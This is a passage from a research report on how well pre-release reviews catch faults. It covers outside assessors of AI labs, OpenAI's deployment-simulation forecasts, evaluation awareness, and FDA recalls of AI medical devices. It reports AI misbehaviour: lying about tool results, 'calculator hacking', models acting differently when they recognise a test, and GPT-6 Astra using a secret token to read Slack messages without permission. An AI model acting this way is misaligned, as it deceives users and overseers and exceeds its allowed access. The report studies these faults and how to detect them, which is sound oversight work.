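| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto it | Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
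| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce can say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

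On paper, METR has the widest access and the greatest freedom to publish. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company should see findings that the public cannot.

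The restrictions on talking to employees may matter most. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

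The Chinese interviews make Von Arx's criticism more persuasive. A boss's hint to let the defenders win would not show up in test results or technical documents. An assessor would probably learn of it from a private conversation, and a junior tester is less likely to start that conversation if the company has to be told about it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so readers have to trust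 METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic has since published its October terms, which address part of the complaint by ruling out a veto by Anthropic, but they do not give METR power to stop a release. METR has openly stated that Anthropic removed most of its best evidence, which is a modest sign that it will report things that embarrass the company.

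### Whether the assessors will count missed faults

OpenAI's agreement with METR is the most likely to produce data on missed faults. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will choose its own priorities, and its search will include failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors "may have missed". Transluce will study how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, which is close to studying the tests' sensitivity. Its public report will cover only released models.

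METR will publish assessments of incidents, risks and practices at Anthropic. These may reveal faults that the company's own checks missed, but a few examples would not be enough to estimate how often that happens.

METR could estimate one at OpenAI by searching the training records before seeing the monitors' flags, then measuring the overlap between its findings and the flags, as with the two red teams described earlier. If METR and the monitors tend to miss the same faults, the monitors would look better than they are. The estimate would also apply to only one training run and would not show how many faults reach users after a release.

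A reviewer's hours, access and publication rights indicate effort and independence, but the share of faults the reviewer finds has to be estimated separately. The weather-software testers found a critical flaw even though their leaders wanted the defenders to win. A team with six months, full access and complete freedom to publish could still miss a rare harm.

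## Forecasts made before release and checked afterwards

A developer can test its review by predicting how often a new model will misbehave and comparing that prediction with how often it does after release. Developers seldom do this publicly. The main exception is deployment simulation, which Williams and colleagues developed at OpenAI and tried on several releases in the GPT-5 series.

### How deployment simulation works

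The method replays real conversations with the new model in place of the old one:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with its current model, removes identifying details, and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
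4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grading procedure for each kind, and counts how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the model, it applies the same grading procedures to real conversations with it and compares the two sets of rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for help with a tax form. The simulation keeps the request and everything before it, discards the old model's answer, and has the new model answer instead. Because the sample is random, the share of bad replies in it estimates the share in actual use without the weighting that a deliberately skewed sample needs.

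Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model did the grading. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the results may not hold for them.

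In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the team had seen the real rates. The team made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The paper describes the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered, but its main analysis uses the April forecasts, which came too late to have informed the release decision.

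### What the forecasts got right

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times between models, the simulation was right 84% of the time about whether it would become more or less common. For nine kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues could also compare the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real users' messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In that comparison, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54%).

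OpenAI uses the challenging prompts in launch decisions, so they reasonably represent one part of its review. They don't represent the work of an expert red team, which changes its approach as it learns how a model responds and looks for serious faults rather than predicting how common each one will be. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether simulation finds more faults than a good red team does.

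The simulation's lead over the challenging prompts also looks smaller on closer inspection. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model scored 0% for unsafe answers. The prompts therefore predicted neither a rise nor a fall, and the team counted each tie as an error. On the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven. Nine of the original 13 cases came from the retrospective analyses. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, neither method did much better than chance. The simulation was right in eight of 14 cases and the prompts in nine.

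The forecast rates were usually about the right size. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a behaviour that really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies might have a forecast of 15. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Measured for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
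| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most useful successful forecast was for lying about tools, where a model misreports or invents what a search or other tool returned. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. A developer who learned of such a rise before release could try to fix it.

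### Where assuming no change did as well

A developer can also make a forecast with no extra work by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods. The largest error was about fivefold for the old model's rates and 21-fold for the simulation.

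Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and real rates across the three releases. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because common misbehaviours tend to stay common and rare ones rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is just under 0.9 whether the forecast comes from the simulation or from the old model's rates.

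The best argument for the simulation is that it did well on the behaviours that changed most. It predicted more accurately than the old rates on eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to reviewers, but they do not know before release which behaviours will change that much, so they cannot trust the simulation only for those. If it predicts a sharp rise, they have to work out whether the model has got worse or the simulation is wrong, and OpenAI accepts that occasional large errors make this harder.

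The results were sensitive to small mistakes in the analysis. With the April forecasts as registered, the simulation was slightly more accurate on average than the old rates, though luck could easily explain the difference. The team then found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rates look less accurate than they were. After the correction, the simulation was less accurate than the old rates.

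The simulation's lead over the challenging prompts also shrank. When the team compared forecast rates rather than directions, the simulation was closer for six of the nine kinds of harmful content. With the forecasts from before the release, chance alone would produce an average advantage as large as the simulation's 13% of the time. That figure was about 0.6% in the April analysis and 4.7% after the team corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts. Williams and colleagues published all these versions and do not treat the final one as confirmation, because they had already seen the real rates when they made the corrections.

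The check also depends on the graders, and more careful statistics would not correct their errors. It compares what they flag before release with what they flag afterwards, so if a grader misses half the cases of some behaviour both times, the forecast will still look accurate. Graders can also raise false alarms. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score for hate on the challenging prompts to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

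### Calculator hacking

Forecasting how often a known misbehaviour will occur is easier than finding one that nobody has listed. The record has one example of a new kind of misbehaviour. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

Williams and colleagues ran their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and concluded that it would have exposed the habit before release. But they ran it after release, when they already knew what to look for. The habit was also easy to detect, since OpenAI measured no other misaligned behaviour at a higher rate. One success in one attempt is compatible with a sensitivity from about 2.5% to 100%.

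The count of new faults is also limited, because it includes only those that somebody noticed. When the team audited real GPT-5.4 conversations, it found no new kind of misbehaviour. But the audit would have missed any fault it cannot recognise, both before and after release, so this result does not rule out such faults.

Calculator hacking also had the least accurate forecast. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. A reviewer who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate of 11 would have expected the behavior to become less common, but it became three times as common.

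To find the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages that users had already sent to GPT-5.4. Any difference between these replies and the real ones, beyond chance, must come from the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of the large errors. The team suspects they arose because the simulated replies were generated with different software from the software that served real users, a mismatch it has since dealt with. It calculates that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested with a new forecast.

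### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Simulation may have a clearer advantage in reducing evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave whole transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it which came from tests. They searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that its alignment was being tested. They also searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about oversight, such as how a grader will score an answer.

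| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| The detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The reasoning concerns oversight | 0.12% | 62–76% |

The detector did equally well on tests of ability, including mathematics and programming. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. The rates of the other two signs in simulated conversations were also within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

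These figures make a clean result on an ordinary test weaker evidence of good behaviour. For example, a model might misbehave in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 98.9% of tests, it will misbehave in only about 0.011% of all tests, so 1,000 tests will probably show nothing wrong. Making the tests harder to recognise would be a more efficient way to find the problem than adding more of the same kind.

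The figures do not prove that GPT-5.2, or any other model, behaves like this. The researchers asked the detector directly whether each transcript was a test, and a model that can answer that question may never consider it while doing a task. Even if it does recognise a test, it may not behave differently. Monitoring programs judged more often in the alignment tests than in the simulation that awareness of being tested had affected the model's behaviour, but they relied on the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

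Failures on a test that a model can recognise as a test can also mislead reviewers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, points out that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. Such failures are still worth investigating, but their rate may poorly predict how often the model will do the same in real use.

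### Simulating agents that use tools

Chat conversations are easier to replay than coding agents' tasks. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and what each tool returns depends on files and servers that have since changed. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. It had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI staff, with GPT-5.5 as the new model. A judge model then compared the real and simulated versions of each session and labeled one as real. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when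 it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, apparently without permission.

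Some of Astra's improvement could be due to evaluation awareness. Its reasoning showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but not perfect. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags.

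Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement. But the check relies on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. OpenAI also warns that internal coding differs from what customers do, and treats the result mainly as evidence about its own use of the model.

### Long conversations, new requests and rare harms

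Each simulated chat ends after a single new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This may be because the graders looked only for misbehaviour visible in one reply.

Of the 20 tracked behaviours, the two closest to slow harms are encouraging emotional reliance on the model and reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low for both, by factors of about 3 and 1.7 respectively. Even a perfect forecast would predict only how many replies encourage dependence, not how many users become dependent.

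Old conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once they have a more capable model. This had little effect on the GPT-5.4 forecasts, but GPT-5.4 was a fairly modest step from GPT-5.2. A model with new tools could change what people ask for much more. Even without a new model, rates can shift. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Recent conversations are probably the best to replay, since they are likely to resemble what the new model will face.

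Like any random sample, the method can miss rare harms. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still recommends red teaming and targeted tests for rare dangers. It is also trying to choose conversations more efficiently. Its *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth checking.

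### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI has started to report simulation results when it releases a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. It also forecast a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in bad replies about mental health. OpenAI decided that the rise did not materially change the model's risk. About one comparison in ten would pass the statistical test behind these two findings by chance, so either change might be noise.

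The same document gives some evidence that the simulation had improved. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold, which shows that the simulated setting was close to the real one. This replay does not test a forecast for a new model, whose users may behave differently.

OpenAI had also published estimates for GPT-5.5 before releasing the model, but it never checked them fairly because by July it had changed its simulation so much that the estimates were no longer comparable with the measured rates. OpenAI said it would make such checks a priority for future system cards. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old grading procedure and running it on the new model's conversations, even after adopting a better procedure. Without that check, a forecast may still help with the release decision, but nobody learns how much to trust the next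 forecast.

### Audits with public conversations

Outside assessors can rarely replay a company's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. An outsider can have a newer model write a new final reply to each conversation in a sample, then grade the replies.

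Sheahan and Carroll checked this approach against OpenAI's private data. They replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models and graded the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. About 95% of their estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the same models, found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. This is useful as a rough screen but too imprecise to detect small differences between models.

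WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use. The conversations were more than a year older than the model, so old messages can sometimes bring out a new fault. The method was much worse at predicting the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user.

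Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, probably because it is hard to tell from an answer alone whether the model doubted it.

The public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four laboratories, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both may be measuring a model's general quality, since Petri is meant to bring out dangerous behaviour such as deception, while WildChat consists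 mainly of everyday requests. They also note that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but OpenAI had made that one too.

Nobody has checked the ranking against how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use, because those companies hold the data. No other laboratory seems to have published forecasts of misbehaviour together with the rates it measured after release. Williams and colleagues have urged other laboratories to test how well public conversations predict their own models' safety. Each laboratory could do so by publishing its forecasts before a release and the measured rates a few weeks later, without sharing any private conversations.

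## Cleared medical AI devices and their later recalls

AI laboratories can choose which failures to disclose when their reviews miss something, but medical device makers in the United States have less choice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk devices before companies can sell them. It publishes a list of those that use AI and keeps a public database of recalls. Researchers can therefore count how many of a known number of reviewed products later needed correction, which nobody outside the companies can do for chatbots.

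Cleared medical AI devices are very different from chatbots. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj et al., 2025) examined 903 devices. Of these, 692 were for radiology, and about three-quarters were software with no hardware of their own. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain et al., 2025) found only two generative AI devices among 691.

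### Clearance by comparison

About 97% of the devices on Windecker and colleagues' list reached the market through 510(k) clearance. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the maker picks a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must submit data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

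Those data can include clinical results, but the route does not require prospective testing, in which researchers try the device on new patients and record what happens. A maker of software that flags strokes might instead run it on stored scans with known diagnoses. FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not normally inspect the maker's premises first. Its staff judge the maker's evidence, so they depend on what the maker chose to test, much as journal reviewers depend on a written account of a study.

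The FDA defends the route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. The average submission runs to more than 1,000 pages, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, a stricter process in which the maker must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate. This is a fair answer to the idea that clearance is a formality, but comparison is weaker when the predicate itself had little testing. Lin and colleagues cite research that traced a third of AI devices cleared by this route back to devices without AI, and Windecker and colleagues point out that a voluntarily recalled device can still serve as a predicate.

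The tests that makers report are often small. Fewer than half of the public summaries that Lin and colleagues read gave a sample size, and the median among those was 300. By the rule of three, even a test with no failures in 300 patients is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 100. The FDA may have seen evidence that the summaries leave out.

### What counts as a recall

FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* explains that a company can recall a device without removing it from use, by repairing it, changing its settings or relabelling it on site. Companies usually start recalls themselves after learning of a problem. FDA can order a recall but has rarely needed to. The agency sorts recalls into three classes, from class I, where serious health problems or death are reasonably likely, to class III, where harm is unlikely.

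A recall is usually evidence that release review missed a fault, because the product passed review and later needed correction. The evidence is weaker when the fault arose after clearance, for example from a bad batch of parts or a software update. The database also omits faults that makers fixed before clearance, so it cannot be used to calculate the share of faults that review catches.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events. The study counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, so a problem affecting several products could count several times. Errors of diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

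Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of the device's clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This figure overstates how early recalls come, because newer devices have not yet had time for later recalls. An estimate that allows for this puts the share of devices with at least one recall at 3.4% after one year and 8.2% after five. Roughly two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years therefore had their first recall in the first year, so recalls do appear to be concentrated early. Many of the faults behind these early recalls were probably present at clearance, and a longer or more realistic test might have found some of them.

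Correction can also take a long time. When Lee and colleagues finished their study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A fault may be fixed while its recall is still open, because the FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied that the hazard is gone.

### Clinical studies and the risk of recall

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. We would expect this pattern if testing on patients catches faults.

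Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had collected. The unadjusted figures look similar:

| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

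Combining the last two rows gives an odds ratio of about 3.1, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. The two results are not independent, because both teams started from FDA's list and most of the devices must be the same. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a program for predicting recalls, the number of trial patients mattered most, but this isn't independent confirmation either, because its developers trained it on Lee and colleagues' data.

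The two analyses give different results after adjustment. Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly recalls occur in two groups. Devices with missing study information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 relative to devices with a clinical study, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a large one. They still describe this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. For a typical device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the information is missing.

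Some of the weakening comes from the statistical method. Ren and colleagues had only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible explanations, so they used a method that pulls weak associations towards zero to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. This is sensible with so few recalls, but it can also shrink a real effect.

The two teams also adjusted for different factors. Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device combined software with hardware. Lee and colleagues did not, though they did adjust for whether the company was publicly traded, which Ren and colleagues left out. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices with hardware, compared with 2.1% of those that were software alone. If devices with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, part of the odds ratio of 2.8 reflects faults such as broken locks and bad sensors, which a study of diagnostic accuracy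 would not have caught.

Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems reported after release, which may have removed some of the effect they were looking for. Suppose a maker skips a clinical study and misses a fault, hospitals report the fault, and the maker recalls the device. The missing study caused the recall, but a model that adjusts for the hospitals' reports will attribute little of the recall risk to it. The true association is therefore probably between the two estimates.

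Even a strong association between studies and fewer recalls would not prove that requiring studies prevents recalls, because careful companies may both run more studies and build better devices. Windecker and colleagues' figures also do not show fewer recalls among devices with more rigorous studies. Makers had recalled four of the 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study and one of the 193 whose study used existing records. These recall counts are tiny, and makers may save prospective studies for riskier devices.

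The same problem appears on a larger scale in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a study of devices of all kinds that entered the market from 2008 to 2017. Devices that had gone through premarket approval, the stricter process, were recalled at 2.74 times the rate of 510(k) devices. FDA reserves premarket approval for dangerous products, which can harm people in more ways, so the higher recall rate isn't evidence that strict review makes devices worse.

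### Problems that appear in use

Ren and colleagues also examined what had gone wrong with the devices, using adverse event reports from the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. Use problems, where people did not use a device as its maker expected, affected 31 devices. Makers had recalled 12 of these (39%), compared with 3.6% of devices with no such report. The adjusted hazard ratio was 3.33 (range 0.97 to 10.71).

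Tests on stored scans can't reveal problems in how doctors use the software. Software might find 90% of strokes in such a test and still do harm if doctors take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is well. Reviewers would then have approved a system that failed in practice, even though the test result was correct. To find this problem before release, the maker would have to watch doctors work with the software.

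*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) sorted 162 recalls by their officially recorded root cause. Software design accounted for 68 and use error for only two. Companies were still investigating another 37.

Both findings could be right. A problem report describes what happened, while the root cause is largely the maker's account of why. If a confusing screen leads a nurse to select the wrong patient, the report may describe a problem of use and the maker may blame the software's design. The size of Ren and colleagues' association also needs caution, because a European safety notice is itself a maker's announcement of corrective action. The notice and a US recall may record the same event, and then one hardly predicts the other. Problems of use were also only slightly more common among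 the recalled devices (12) than software faults (11) or wrong outputs (10).

### Three devices out of 1,357

Recalls show some of the faults that got through. They do not show whether patients do better when doctors use a device, which takes a study that measures patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for such studies for every AI device that FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They counted in this way:

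1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. A program collected the registration numbers of clinical trials from FDA's public 510(k) summaries. This linked 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial.
3. They searched for papers that reported those trials, and found them for 12 devices.
4. They classified each trial by its primary endpoint, the main result it set out to measure. In 28 of the 34, this was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. In three, it was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

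This method will miss studies. Trials that began after clearance would not normally appear in the summary, and those that recorded deaths as a secondary result would not count. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not open every summary and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. They also report 34 "prospective" trials but list four of them as retrospective in their own table.

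The method misses a good deal, as other counts confirm. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study in a list of 903, while the method found only 34 in a list of 1,357. For patient outcomes, however, Lin and colleagues got a similarly low result with a different method. They read the summaries of 691 devices and found three that reported outcomes such as survival or vital signs. The exact share of 0.2% is therefore unreliable, but it is safe to conclude that FDA's public record contains patient outcomes for very few AI devices.

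Not every device needs such a trial. Software that outlines an organ on a scan may work well without measurably affecting survival. A missing trial matters more for software that changes which patients doctors treat, because its accuracy on stored data may be a poor guide to patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort the 1,357 devices by risk or autonomy, so their count is not enough to tell how many of the missing trials would have been worth running.

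### Faults that never become recalls

A device is recalled only after someone notices a fault, connects it to the device and tells the maker. Lin and colleagues give an example recall for each of 40 devices. Most involve faults that are hard for a user to overlook, such as a scanner that will not start, an image that appears flipped or software that brings up the wrong patient. Only one describes software with low sensitivity, which had delayed diagnosis and treatment.

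Low sensitivity is much harder to notice. Suppose a maker promises that its software finds 90% of tumours, but at one hospital it finds 75%. Doctors there see mostly correct results, and each missed tumour is discovered months later, if at all, and looks like one patient's bad luck. To detect the shortfall, somebody would have to collect the misses and compare them with the promised rate. Lin and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting may not capture such diagnostic errors, including those that develop as a device's performance drifts. They found 489 adverse event reports, for only 36 of the 691 devices. Of these reports, 458 concerned malfunctions, 30 injuries and one a death.

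Recalls are therefore a poor measure of slow harms, and of rare harms if no hospital sees more than one case. FDA points out that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices face a class I or class II recall in any year. That low rate is reassuring about faults that people notice, but a device would not be recalled for errors that nobody checks for.

Some corrections are also missing from the recall count. Under FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, companies need not report a change that improves a device without reducing a risk to health or remedying a violation of the law. For class III faults, the least serious, they need only keep their own records. The agency issued guidance in 2014, *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements*, but the distinction is hard to apply to software, because an update that makes a program more accurate also means that the old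 version was less accurate. Lee and colleagues left out updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so their count of 60 devices probably understates how many needed a correction.

Companies may also differ in how readily they find and report faults. In Lee and colleagues' data, publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The gap may also arise because large companies tend to have more customers who can notice a fault and more staff to handle complaints. Neither study of recalls adjusted for how often doctors used each device. A fault that affects 1 scan in 10,000 would appear about once a week in a product that reads 10,000 scans a week, and about once in two years in one that reads 100. The second maker could therefore have fewer recalls even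 if its review were no better.

### Whether hospitals test the software themselves

A hospital can check a device on its own patients before relying on it, and may catch problems that the maker and FDA missed. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing under the hospital's own conditions, including its data, staffing and workflow, and again after material changes to the software.

The best figures on how many hospitals do this come from a national survey that Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. It covers predictive models built into hospitals' record systems, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Some of these models handle billing or scheduling and are not medical devices, so the results do not apply directly to the devices in the recall studies. Among hospitals that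 used such models, these shares reported evaluating all or most of them:

| Type of evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Bias | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not available | 58.1% |

About three in ten hospitals did not report checking most of their models for accuracy in 2024. The survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's or health system's own data, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. The true share may be higher, because hospitals described their own practice and nobody inspected the tests. Similar self-reports about surgical checklists proved unreliable.

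The published figures also leave out what the tests found. A hospital that ran its model on 50 old records and one that followed 5,000 new patients could both report that they had tested it. Small local tests can easily miss a serious shortfall. Suppose a hospital tries stroke software on 500 past scans, ten of which show a stroke. If the software finds 70% of strokes instead of the promised 90%, there is still about a 15% chance that it will find at least nine of the ten and the hospital will think it works as promised. A survey that asked how many models hospitals had rejected or changed after testing, and why, would be more informative.

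Some hospitals may also struggle to pass on what they find. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A recall usually starts when the maker learns of a problem, and a hospital that does not know who made its software may not know whom to tell.

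## Case reports of particular releases

Recall records count faults but seldom show what reviewers knew before a product went on sale. Case reports can, at least when a company describes its own decision. For each case we can ask whether anyone found the fault in time, whether the people in charge heard about it, whether they acted, and what finally revealed it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

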